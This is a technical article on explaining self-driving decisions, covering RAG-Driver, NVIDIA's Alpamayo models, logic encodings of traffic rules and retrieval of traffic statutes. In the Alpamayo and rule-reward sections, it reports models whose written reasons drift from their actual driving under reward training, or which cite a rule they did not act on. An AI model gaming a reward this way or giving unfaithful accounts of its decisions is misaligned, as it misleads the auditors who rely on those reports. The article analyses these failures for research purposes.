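Kim and colleagues used the data to train two networks, one that predicted the car's acceleration and change of course and one that generated the explanation. In one version, they trained the second network to focus on the same parts of the image as the first. In another, it could focus on any part. Human judges rated the explanations correct in 66% of cases for the linked version and 64% for the unlinked one. Linking the explanations to the driving made almost no difference to how correct they seemed, so ratings of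 this kind are a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

### RAG-Driver step by step

Later researchers replaced these small networks with multimodal language models. One such system, RAG-Driver (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), looks up similar past drives before it explains the current one.

The system picks eight frames from the video and shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels. A video encoder, which other researchers had trained to match videos with captions, turns the frames into lists of numbers called vectors. A small network then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, so the model can process the video as it would text.

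Next comes retrieval. The system's memory holds the BDD-X training drives, each with its human-written action and reason. To make them searchable, another small network compresses each video, along with 28 readings of speed, acceleration, curvature and course, into a single vector. Yuan and colleagues trained this network on groups of three drives: a starting drive *a*, a drive *p* that people had described in similar words, and a drive *n* that they had described differently. The training minimizes

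max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + margin, 0)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the vectors of *a* and *p*. The result is zero only if *n* is farther from *a* than *p* is, by at least the margin. Drives with similar descriptions therefore end up close together even if they look different on video. For a new scene, the system retrieves the two drives whose vectors are most similar to its own.

It puts both drives into the prompt as worked examples, each with its video, readings, action and reason, followed by the current drive. It can fit only two examples because each takes up about 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words), and the language model can handle only 4,096 at once.

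Finally, the model answers three questions in turn: what the car is doing, why, and what its next speed and course will be. It writes the numbers as text, like the rest of its answers. In Yuan and colleagues' sample prompt, the car in the retrieved example stops "because traffic has stopped in front", and the expected answer for the current car is identical, so the model could have got that explanation right by copying it.

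RAG-Driver uses retrieval-augmented generation to retrieve driving examples. Its memory contains no statutes, so it can retrieve a person's description of a similar stop but not the legal provision that required the stop. Retrieving legal text is a separate technique.

### Scoring explanations by shared words

Yuan and colleagues scored the explanations with three standard measures of how much the model's sentence overlaps with one that a person wrote. BLEU-4 counts how many of the model's sequences of one to four words also occur in the human sentence. METEOR gives some credit for synonyms and different forms of a word. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset.

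BLEU can give a false explanation a high score. Suppose the human wrote "because the light is red" and the model writes "because the light is green". Four of the five words match, as do three of the four two-word sequences, two of the three three-word sequences and one of the two four-word sequences. BLEU-4 multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives about 67 out of 100 for an explanation that is the opposite of the truth. "Since it faces a red signal" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no two-word sequence with the human sentence. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out such extremes, but the score still depends on how closely the wording matches.

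These are the CIDEr scores for RAG-Driver, for the same model without retrieval, and for ADAPT, an earlier system built specifically for explaining driving:

| System | BDD-X: action | BDD-X: reason | London: action | London: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 247.5 | 102.6 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| RAG-Driver without retrieval | 222.1 | 58.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| RAG-Driver | 260.8 | 109.1 | 48.9 | 17.1 |

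The scores for reasons are much lower than for actions, probably because a stop is easier to recognize than its cause. Retrieval nearly doubled the BDD-X score for reasons. It also reduced the average error in course from 5.6 to 4.5 degrees but did not improve speed predictions. Some of the gain in the text scores may therefore have come from imitating the annotators' phrasing better.

The London test used 58 question-and-answer pairs from drives that a professional driving instructor had narrated. Yuan and colleagues did not retrain the model for London, and its memory still held only BDD-X drives. The model scored about twice as high as ADAPT on reasons, but far below its own result on BDD-X. The instructor may have phrased things differently, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were that much worse.

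American examples are also risky for legal explanations in London. British traffic drives on the left, so a British driver crosses oncoming traffic when turning right. A search that matched a London left turn with an American one could return an example of a driver waiting for oncoming cars, which would not be a reason to wait when turning left in London.

An experiment in the original BDD-X paper suggests that a high score can be weak evidence of a good explanation. Kim and colleagues took 165 clips for which two workers had described the action identically, and compared the workers' reasons, which had a CIDEr score of about 201. When the researchers replaced one worker's reason with a reason from a different video with the same action, the score was still about 137. Someone who knew only the action, such as that the car was slowing down, could therefore get about two-thirds of the human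 score without watching the video.

RAG-Driver is now mainly of historical interest. It needed about four seconds per answer on a powerful data-center chip, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 50 meters in that time.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo models

The chipmaker NVIDIA has since developed this approach much further. Its technical paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, now called Alpamayo 1, that writes a short reason before it plans a trajectory. NVIDIA calls this text a chain of causation. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) gives the example "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones."

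The paper criticizes earlier datasets for vague advice such as "be cautious", for details that had no effect on the driving, and for reasons that refer to events that hadn't happened yet, an easy mistake for annotators who can see the whole video. NVIDIA therefore split the labeling into two stages. Annotators first saw only the two seconds before a decision and listed what might matter, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a stop sign. Then they saw the next six seconds, discarded clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and chose what the car did from a fixed list of decisions. Finally, they wrote a reason based on the causes they had listed, adding the route or a traffic signal where relevant.

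People checked only about a tenth of the labels. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest, following a similar procedure. To evaluate the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present, and whether they explained the decision, but not whether the decision was legally required. GPT-5 was grading labels of a kind it had helped write, although its answers agreed with human evaluators' answers 92% of the time.

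When the finished model drives, its language model writes the reason from the camera images and the car's recent motion. A smaller network, the action expert, then refines random numbers in several steps into a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to the language model's entire stored state, which covers both the images and the reason. It could therefore plan from the images without using the reason, and only separate tests can show whether it does.

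NVIDIA trained the model to imitate recorded driving and the labeled reasons, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and developers reward the better ones. For one reward, another model graded from 0 to 5 how well the generated reason agreed with the labeled one. A second reward depended on whether the trajectory did what the reason described. This was necessary because training on the grades alone improved the reasons but made them match the driving less well. A third reward favored smooth, collision-free paths close to the human driver's.

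Learning to write reasons seems to have improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 meters from the path the human drove, compared with 0.99 meters for a version that wrote no reasons. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. The whole calculation took 99 milliseconds, 70 of them for the reason, which is fast enough for driving. NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets.

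Its successor is much larger. The version released in August has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA trained it on about 3.7 million reasons, up from 700,000, according to its model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). But it isn't the best at explaining. NVIDIA reported that it scored 0.433 on the company's own benchmark for reasoning about driving, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

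NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the models published by August as teachers that run in data centers, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. The company expected the first production vehicles with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Its November post, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), describes a smaller version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, meant to run in the car.

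### Why these are not legal explanations

NVIDIA also promotes the written reasons as a way to make driving decisions auditable. These reasons may well help an engineer find out whether the system overlooked a pedestrian. But to determine whether the car obeyed the law, an auditor needs a legal provision to check the facts against, and the labels do not include one.

The labeling method discourages legal reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* gives "due to traffic rules" as an example of a superficial cause in older datasets. The criticism is fair, because the phrase could justify almost anything. But NVIDIA fixed it by having annotators name the object the car reacted to, whereas a lawyer would have asked which rule applied.

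They also had to prefer the most immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the correct label is the stopped car, not the light. This works well as a causal explanation, because the car would have had to stop there even if the light had been green. But if the car in front then ran the red light, the label would no longer give the car behind a reason to stay stopped, even though the law would still require it to.

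The word "yield" is especially ambiguous. NVIDIA defines it as slowing or stopping "to concede priority" to others, and its examples include pedestrians, emergency vehicles and cars that cut in. A driver who cuts in usually has no legal priority, so letting them in is often courtesy or self-protection. The definitions also note that a car may need to yield despite having the right-of-way, to avoid a collision. A single category for not yielding covers both when the car has priority over a pedestrian and when the pedestrian chooses to let it go first. These labels therefore provide little information for training a model to distinguish a legal duty from a favor.

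At an intersection with stop signs on all sides, the model generated the explanation that the presence of an SUV and a pickup truck "necessitates yielding". The ego vehicle did yield, and in the paper this reasoning counts as correct because the other two vehicles had entered the intersection first. But the explanation omits that fact, which is the legally important one. If the ego vehicle had arrived first, the SUV and the truck would still have been present, but they would have had to wait.

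Better scoring would not solve this on its own. *Alpamayo-R1* dismisses BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr as measures of "shallow text similarity". A model that grades meaning can distinguish a red light from a green one, but it still compares the answer with a reference label. If that label is "yield to the SUV" and includes no legal basis, an answer that also omits the legal basis can get full marks.

### Adding the law afterwards

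Developers of such models can reasonably reply that nobody can write rules for everything that happens on a road, and that a model trained on thousands of hours of driving may react sensibly to a scene no programmer thought of. NVIDIA's results offer some support for this. Among models that knew the planned route, writing reasons reduced the error in the predicted path by 12% in difficult scenes but only by about 5% in ordinary ones. However, NVIDIA selected the difficult scenes itself, and carefully written rules might have covered many of them.

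A separate program can also supply the law later. Alpamayo's labels already distinguish the decision from its causes, and the newest model can output "yield" as a separate label. According to NVIDIA, it can also mark the objects it refers to in the camera image, which would help a program match "the SUV" to a vehicle whose position and speed the car has measured. Finding the provision afterwards is acceptable in principle, since a car's duty to yield does not depend on its motive. But the program can't recover unrecorded facts, such as whether the school bus had its signal on. It would also have to present the provision as a legal assessment of the action, without suggesting that the car had consulted it.

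At the Los Angeles junction, a model like Alpamayo might write "Yield to the oncoming car and the pedestrian in the crosswalk." This would probably score well because it closely resembles what a human annotator would write. But the sentence mentions neither section 21801 nor section 21950, and it would also fit a driver who had priority and was politely letting both of them go first. A second program could take the car, the pedestrian and the planned turn from the sentence, get the distance, speed and Walk signal from the perception software, and work out that the vehicle had a duty to yield to both. If a mattress fell off a truck into the crosswalk and the road was otherwise empty, the learned model could well stop and name the obstacle, which a programmer's list of reasons to wait might not include. The second program would find nobody with right-of-way, and should then report that the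 car stopped to avoid a collision and not cite a duty to yield.

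## Writing traffic rules as logic

A program can cite section 21801 to explain a stop for an oncoming car only if the section is in a form that a computer can evaluate. Researchers therefore write the provision as a logical formula, with conditions on one side and a duty on the other. When the conditions hold, the rule "fires", and a program can take the explanation from it. The conditions are the facts, the section number attached to the rule identifies the provision, and the duty is the conclusion. Unlike a model trained on commentary, the program doesn't have to imitate how people talk about driving. But people have to write the formulas, and other software has to check whether the conditions hold.

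### Logic with a clock

Ordinary logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". That is enough to express a duty that applies at a single moment, such as staying out of the intersection while the light is red. But many traffic duties extend over time. A driver at a stop sign must stop before entering the intersection, and a driver turning left must keep yielding until the way is clear.

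Temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli pioneered, adds words for time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the examples "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". To evaluate such a formula, a program treats the drive as a series of snapshots. Every predicate is either true or false in each snapshot. "Always p" holds if p is true in the current snapshot and all later ones, and "eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one of them. "p until q" holds if p stays true up to the snapshot in which q becomes true.

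The standard definition of "p until q" requires q to become true at some point, so a literal translation of a statute can give the wrong result. A car that waits for a safe gap that never comes would violate "wait until the gap is safe", although it did exactly what the law requires. Writing the rule as "always, if the gap is not safe, do not go" avoids this problem.

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to these operators, so a rule can require something to happen within the next second or to have lasted for three seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a similar timed logic to describe dangerous traffic situations, which a program could find in driving logs.

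### A German priority rule

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) encodes five German rules, which cover stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority signs and left turns. It draws on the StVO, court decisions, legal commentary and feedback from lawyers.

Their priority rule forbids the ego vehicle to enter an intersection if it would endanger another vehicle that has right-of-way. Suppose the ego vehicle faces a give-way sign and wants to turn left, while another car approaches from the side on a priority road and is going straight. With shortened names, the part of the formula for this case is:

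always [ turningLeft(ego) ∧ goingStraight(other) ∧ hasPriority(other, ego) ∧ ¬oncoming(other, ego) ⇒ (always notEndanger(ego, other)) ∨ ¬inIntersection(ego) ]

The symbols ∧, ∨, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". To decide who has priority, Maierhofer and colleagues gave each traffic sign a score for each direction of travel. Going straight on a priority road scores 5, a road without a sign 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. The other car scores 5 and the ego vehicle scores 2, so the other car has priority. The condition ¬oncoming excludes traffic from the opposite direction, which the left-turn rule covers. If all four conditions hold, the ego vehicle must either stay out of the intersection or enter without endangering the other car.

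"Endanger" needs its own definition. While the ego vehicle is in the area where the two paths cross, the other car must not arrive there within the next 1.0 second, and the ego vehicle must not make it brake. If the other car gets there first, the ego vehicle may not follow within 0.5 seconds. Braking counts only if the other car is at most 15 meters away and slowing by at least 1 meter per second squared. The definition therefore excludes a driver who brakes hard at 30 meters and finishes braking before 15, even though section 8 of the StVO also forbids substantially impeding someone with priority.

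A program checking a recording can look up whether the other car arrived within a second, but a vehicle in traffic has to predict this, and its explanation should present it as a prediction: "The vehicle is waiting at a give-way sign. A car on the priority road is going straight, and the vehicle predicts that entering now would endanger it." Maierhofer and colleagues list the legal sources beside each rule, so the program can attach the right sections to the explanation without searching for them.

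In logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car on an empty road also satisfies the priority rule. The program should therefore cite the rule in an explanation only when the rule's conditions hold. According to Maierhofer and colleagues, developers can build the rules into a planner or use them to check trajectories. A checker's result may be correct and come with the right law, but that rule did not produce the action.

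The researchers tested the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two real German intersections, almost all drivers obeyed the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. Many of those who broke it had rolled slowly past the sign. But the formula requires drivers to stand still for three seconds, while the legal text requires only that they stop, so a driver who stopped for two seconds would break the formula but probably not the law. High compliance is weak evidence that a formula is correct, because drivers would also comply with one that was too lenient. The hand-made scenarios are more informative because the researchers knew in advance which vehicle was in the wrong.

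### How close is a hazard?

The same method works for the left turn in Los Angeles. The duty toward the oncoming car in section 21801(a) becomes:

always [ turningLeft(ego) ∧ oncoming(other, ego) ∧ hazard(other, ego) ⇒ ¬enterPath(ego, other) ]

A formula for section 21950(a) would have the same structure, with a pedestrian in the crosswalk in place of the oncoming car. Few lawyers would object to either formula, because the difficult word, "hazard", is still undefined. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) recommend writing the rule with its vague terms intact, then giving each term a concrete meaning. It is easy to stop after the first step. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a formalization of the Highway Code that turns the advice to wait for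 a "safe gap" into a single symbol, SG. The formula is exact, but a car can't use it to decide whether to go until somebody defines SG.

One way to define a hazard is by time:

hazard(other, ego) ⇔ T_other − T_ego < m

Here T_other is the time until the oncoming car reaches the ego vehicle's path, T_ego is the time the ego vehicle needs to get clear, and m is a safety margin. In the original example, the car arrives in three seconds and the turn takes four. T_other − T_ego is therefore minus one second, so the car is a hazard under any sensible margin.

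If the oncoming car is six seconds away, the difference is two seconds and the answer depends on the margin, m. The car is not a hazard with the German researchers' margin of 1.0 second, but it is with the 3.7 seconds that follow from the European approval regulation. At 30 miles per hour, the shorter margin makes every oncoming car within 220 feet a hazard, and the longer one every car within about 340 feet. For a car between those distances, the two margins would produce opposite explanations under the same statute. California law sets neither margin, so whoever picks one is interpreting the law, and the explanation should state the margin so that others can dispute it.

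Section 21801 covers the whole turning movement, including any time the ego vehicle spends waiting for the pedestrian. If the pedestrian would hold the vehicle in the oncoming lane for three extra seconds, the turn takes seven seconds instead of four, and a car six seconds away is a hazard under either margin. An encoder who calculated T_ego from the length of the turn alone would leave out this delay.

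A learned planner also accepts some gaps in traffic and refuses others, but nobody can look up its threshold. If the threshold is written down, a lawyer can object to it before a crash.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Traffic law is full of exceptions. A solid line normally forbids crossing, but a German driver may sometimes cross one to get past a broken-down vehicle. If someone simply wrote down both "never cross a solid line" and "crossing is allowed when a vehicle blocks the lane", the two rules would contradict each other whenever a vehicle blocked the lane, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

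*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) puts exceptions into a rule's conditions, so that a car must not cross a solid line unless an exception applies. This works only if whoever encodes the rule thinks of every exception. Maierhofer and colleagues' right-before-left rule, for example, treats any road without a priority sign as an ordinary road. As published, it has no predicate for field and forest tracks, although section 8 of Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) denies priority to vehicles coming out of them. A car using this rule would wait for a tractor coming out of such a track on the right and cite a priority that the tractor doesn't have.

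The encoder can instead use defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. The encoder writes the ban and the exception separately and states that the exception prevails. When the legislature adds an exception, the encoder can add a rule without changing the old one. Explanations also improve, because they can mention the defeated rule: "The solid line would normally forbid crossing, but the exception for a blocked lane applies."

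In a real conflict, the car can't obey both rules, and neither contains an exception for the case. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can avoid the child only by crossing the solid line. Maierhofer and colleagues mention *rulebooks*, which rank rules to determine which one a planner should break. Any sensible ranking puts the child's safety above the line rule. But the developer chooses the ranking, and it does not make the crossing lawful. A truthful explanation would be that the car broke the line rule to avoid hitting someone. Whether that excuses the violation would be left to a court.

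Rules are easier to rank when one of them is only advice. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) presents RoTRA, a tool that gives simulated cars the rules that currently apply and marks each as required or recommended. A car that can't follow every rule can then drop a recommendation before it breaks a legal requirement, and its explanation can distinguish between the two.

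### A reasoner that checks a language model

Finding the relevant rules and facts among many is hard for a purely logical system. In *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2025) therefore use language models for this step and a logic program to make the final judgment. With legal experts, they encoded 25 German traffic rules for situations where a stopped vehicle blocks the road.

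Two language-model agents first discuss the scene and propose an action, such as overtaking. Another agent searches the encoded rules for those relevant to the action. If a rule depends on a fact the system doesn't have yet, such as whether a vehicle is in the oncoming lane, a language model writes a database query to get it. The database is an *ontology*, a structured description of the scene that also records general knowledge, such as that snow is a kind of adverse weather.

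Finally, a reasoner written in Prolog, a logic programming language, tries to prove that the action complies with the rules. It works backward from the action to the conditions that would permit it. It evaluates exceptions first to determine whether the ban on crossing the solid line still applies. If the proof fails, the agents propose another action. If it succeeds, the reasoner works out what else the car must do, such as keeping 1.5 meters from a motorcycle.

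Wang and colleagues tested the system on 60 computer-generated scenes, 15 each of overtaking, passing within the lane, making a U-turn and waiting. They compared it with the language model GPT-4o, which received the rules as ordinary text, along with four worked examples and instructions to reason step by step.

| | GPT-4o with rules as text | GPT-4o with the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen actions that were correct (precision) | 82.1% | 95.8% |
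| Share of correct actions that it chose (recall) | 86.3% | 93.6% |
| F1, which combines the two | 84.2% | 94.7% |

The reasoner helped overall but did worse than the plain language model on overtaking. Most of its errors there came from badly written database queries. The plain model tended to favor overtaking, which may have helped its score on those scenes. Both systems also received the applicable rules, so the test did not measure whether the search agent can find them. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, and the reasoner's overall advantage might be smaller with a current model.

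The reasoner's proof shows why overtaking was allowed, but not why the car overtook when it could have waited. The language models proposed overtaking, and the system accepts the first proposal that passes. An explanation could truthfully cite the exception as the reason the crossing was lawful, but not as the reason the car overtook.

The published rules also show how easily a traffic rule can lose some of its meaning when it is translated into logic. The text of the solid-line exception covers any obstacle and allows crossing only "if safe". The formula covers only broken-down vehicles, so a fallen tree would not trigger it, and its only safety condition is the absence of oncoming traffic. In the rule for red lights, the text forbids overtaking, passing and U-turns, but the printed formula has a "not" sign in front of only the last two. This is probably a misprint, but if the running program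 contained the same error, the reasoner could output a red light as grounds for overtaking.

### Where the facts come from

Wang and colleagues' scenes came as lists of correct data, but a real car has to work out from its sensors whether anything is coming, and it can get this wrong. In the solid-line exception, the reasoner correctly concludes that the car may cross from the premises "a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane", "the line is solid" and "no vehicle is oncoming". If the cameras missed a motorcycle, the third premise and the conclusion are both false. The proof is still valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, so checking every logical step would not reveal the error.

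Prolog makes this danger worse because it treats any statement it can't prove as false. If the query for oncoming vehicles fails, the program proceeds as if there are none. The person encoding the rule could instead require evidence that the sensors covered the whole oncoming lane and detected no vehicles. Missing data would then make the car wait, which is the safer mistake, although a car with a poor view might wait a long time.

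Errors are especially likely in rules with many conditions. The solid-line exception, for example, has ten. If software got each condition right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all ten right about 90% of the time.

One way to obtain predicates is to ask a vision-language model. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B without training it further. The prompt defines each predicate and adds consistency requirements. For example, the model may choose only one label for the road surface, and if it reports someone crossing, it must also report that a pedestrian is present. A program then converts the answer into a list of true-or-false values for the reasoner. Such checks catch contradictions, but a model that overlooks a pedestrian can still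 give a consistent answer. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy, although it could have been measured because the images came from CARLA, a driving simulator that records what is really in each scene.

Predicates can also come from measurements. Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026) define 83 of them in *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, using fixed formulas over positions, speeds and map data. They compared the more complex ones with human judgments in 200 scenarios from each of two datasets of recorded driving, nuPlan and nuScenes. The average F1 score was 0.94 on nuPlan and 0.93 on nuScenes. For "yieldsTo", the predicate closest to right-of-way, it was 0.88 and 0.90. These scores don't measure how well a vision-language model recognizes predicates, because the formulas worked on annotated data. Extracting the same predicates from sensor data is future work, and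 the scores would probably be lower.

"yieldsTo" is also a poor substitute for a legal duty to yield. It holds if one road user slows enough to let another cross and then drives on, whether or not the law required this. Because the formula depends on what happens in the four seconds afterwards, a car can't use it to decide what to do now. It also requires the two directions of travel to differ by between 25 and 155 degrees. In the Los Angeles example, the waiting ego vehicle and the oncoming car face each other, at about 180 degrees, so "yieldsTo" would not hold between them.

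In a further experiment, Chouai and colleagues gave a vision-language model the predicates as input. With a list that included the relevant traffic signals and their colors, the model's accuracy on questions about traffic lights rose from 53.2% to 71.5%. The model was small, and a stronger one would presumably do better, but a logical reasoner given the fact that the light is red would always use it.

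### Rules as a training reward

Dagda and colleagues encode parts of Britain's Highway Code as three predicates, or checks, in PyReason, a program for logical reasoning, and use them to train a driving model. The speed check calculates limits based on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and applies the lowest. The distance check multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as one for a wet road. The priority check requires the car to slow down for pedestrians in certain situations, such as when they are waiting to cross a road the car is turning into.

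The driving model, a small vision-language-action model, first learned to imitate an automated driver on about 20,000 simulated images. During reinforcement learning, it tried four actions for each image. A simple model of vehicle motion predicted the outcome of each action, and PyReason scored that outcome +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every rule it broke. The reward was the average of these scores over the applicable rules, plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

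On about 3,600 held-out images, the best of three training methods raised the share of checks that the model passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. Despite its initial score, the model had a serious failure before the rule training, as it never slowed down when the priority check required it. After the training, it always did. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance hardly improved. All of this was done offline on stored images, so the model's driving decisions never affected the situations it faced next.

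"Compliance" here also means only that the model passed the researchers' checks. The speed check is based on Highway Code rule 125, which is advice, and the researchers chose the numbers in the checks themselves. They also tested the model with the same kind of predicates they used to train it. If the vision-language model missed a pedestrian, the priority check did not apply, so no violation was counted.

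A driving model trained in this way may not have learned the rules themselves. When the researchers left the priority check out of the reward, the model failed that check in only 6.1% of cases, down from 100% before reinforcement learning. When they left out the speed check instead, it failed the priority check in 5.4% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on rewarding the model for giving way. It may have come from imitating the automated driver more closely, or from braking more often, which helps with all three checks. An explanation that the car slowed down because of the priority rule could be wrong even though the rule was part of its training.

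The model's written reasoning does not establish whether it acted because of a rule. It learned to write that reasoning from automatically generated descriptions of the scene, the situation and the right reaction. The rule reward and the researchers' evaluation scored only its actions. Rewarding a model for citing the rule that fired would improve its citations, but it could learn to cite the correct rule while still braking for another reason.

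### A commercial rule engine

The companies behind the RDFox rule engine promise that their product Ignite.Drive will do much of the encoding for carmakers. Computer Weekly quotes Felix Kortmann, chief technology officer of FORVIA HELLA's software venture, as saying it reduces the need for "manual, market-by-market rule coding". If true, this would remove one of the main obstacles to rule-based explanations.

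The public evidence for this is thin. Larkin writes that the partners have demonstrated the system, and IT Brief UK reports that companies in finance, manufacturing and healthcare already use RDFox. This suggests that the engine is mature, but reasoning quickly over rules is a different task from translating statutes correctly. Oxford Semantic Technologies' product page, *Autonomous Vehicles*, makes the advertising claim that RDFox "will overcome any challenge thrown at it". A carmaker would want to know how many provisions the system covers, who checked the translations, and how often its verdicts differ from a traffic lawyer's on the same recorded drives. Until the companies publish this information, their "deterministic evidence" is a commercial claim.

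### Is the encoding worth the work?

The main advantage of encoded rules is that people can trace a mistake to its source. If a car wrongly waits for the tractor on the forest track, an engineer can find the rule it applied, see that the exception is missing, and correct the rule for every car at once. If a model trained on commentary makes the same mistake, the engineer can retrain it on more examples but can't be sure what else will change.

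Writing traffic rules as logic takes considerable work, and so far the results cover only small parts of the law. Maierhofer and colleagues' five rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, police officers' signals and blocked views. They could therefore handle the oncoming car in a German version of the Los Angeles example, but not the person in the crosswalk. The work also requires sources beyond the statute. For an earlier set of highway rules, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) also used an international convention and court decisions. In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2023) complain that the rules are written in inconsistent and ambiguous language. They propose a restricted form of English instead, which lawyers could presumably check more easily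 than formulas.

Language models can do some of the drafting. Wang and colleagues had a model translate their structured rules into logic, then reviewed the results. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone with legal knowledge still has to check each formula against the law, as the missing "not" sign shows.

Updating the encoding when the law changes takes less work than creating it. When a legislature amends a provision, the encoder changes the formula and runs it on recorded drives to see which verdicts differ. Court decisions are harder to keep up with, because a ruling on what counts as a hazard may change a threshold while the statute's wording stays the same. Adapting the encoding to another country is harder still, because the rules and thresholds need a new legal review, though predicates such as "oncoming" can stay.

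Writing right-of-way rules as logic is probably worth the work, because the rules are few, cars apply them at almost every junction, and they often determine who was at fault in a collision. Cars need most of the traffic code much less often, and for those provisions it may be less work to look up the original text when a situation calls for it.

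## Retrieving traffic rules and judging each action against them

A language model can read a statute in its original wording, so nobody has to translate the law into formulas. But the traffic law that applies in one city fills hundreds of pages, and only a few sentences matter at any one junction. Developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for the relevant passages and a language model compares them with a description of the scene to decide which actions they allow. The model can cite these passages in its explanation so that readers can look them up, although the search may have found the wrong ones.

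### Searching a handbook by keyword

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLaDA, an early system of this kind designed to help tourists and self-driving cars adapt to local rules. LLaDA takes the driver's plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected, and the entire local driver's handbook. In the paper's main example, a driver with a California license is about to turn right at a red light in New York City when someone honks.

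The language model GPT-4 first extracts one or two short phrases from the plan and the unexpected event. A program copies every handbook paragraph that contains one of the phrases. GPT-4 then reads those paragraphs and writes a new plan in fewer than 20 words. In this case, the new plan is to wait for the green light, because New York City generally forbids right turns on red. The search is the weak point because it can miss relevant paragraphs that use different words. In an example for Germany, the phrases were "Go straight" and "honk", so the program would skip a paragraph about sounding the horn that contains neither phrase.

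Li and colleagues showed 24 people the relevant local law and asked them to rate the instructions for eight situations. About 70% judged that the instructions strictly followed the law, while 83% found them very or extremely helpful, so some people found an instruction helpful without considering it strictly lawful. One published example shows how this can happen. For a driver on a German highway with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, LLaDA's instruction was to move right. But in slow or stationary traffic, section 11 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to open a lane between the leftmost lane and the one next to it, so a driver in the leftmost lane has to move left.

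LLaDA's guidance had a small effect on a self-driving car. The researchers trained a planner on recordings from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and tested it in Boston, where traffic drives on the right. The guidance reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 meters and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Neither figure measures whether the car obeyed the law.

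### From camera images to a search query

DriveReg searches for traffic rules by meaning instead of by keyword, and it judges each possible action separately. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current system. An earlier version of the paper (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains some details and examples missing from the later one. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls the approach experimental but suggests that language models could serve as legal advisers to the planner.

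The system starts with a multimodal language model:

V(I, g) → (c, q)

Here V is the model, I is the set of camera images, and g is the direction the route takes next (left, right or forward). The model describes the road layout, then looks more closely at the signs, road users and lane markings that matter for the maneuver. It outputs a scene description, c, and a short search query, q.

A program also uses g to list candidate actions. For a left turn, these are turning at the current speed, turning while accelerating, and turning while slowing down. The list leaves out the right action in the Los Angeles example, where the ego vehicle is standing at the line and should wait. The system could reject all three turns, and the reasons for rejecting them would provide most of a good explanation for waiting. But the published method does not specify what the car should do when no action is left.

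The images also limit what the explanation can contain. A still image can show an oncoming car but not its speed. Unless other sensors supply the speed, the language model has to guess whether the car is "close enough to constitute a hazard" under section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code. The logical version of that rule at least stated a safety margin that a lawyer could dispute.

### Searching by meaning

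For Boston, the 2024 collection contained parts of the city's traffic regulations, chapter 89 of the Massachusetts General Laws, two chapters of the state driver's manual, 12 court cases and 10 driving norms, such as taking turns where two lanes merge. The researchers converted the manual's pictures into text labels so the search could find them.

A search can return only what is in the collection. Massachusetts's main rule on stopping for school buses is in chapter 90 of the General Laws, which the 2024 version of Cai and colleagues' system did not include. The system correctly decided that a car could pass a stopped school bus on a divided road, but the source it found was the driver's manual rather than the statute, which a judge would want.

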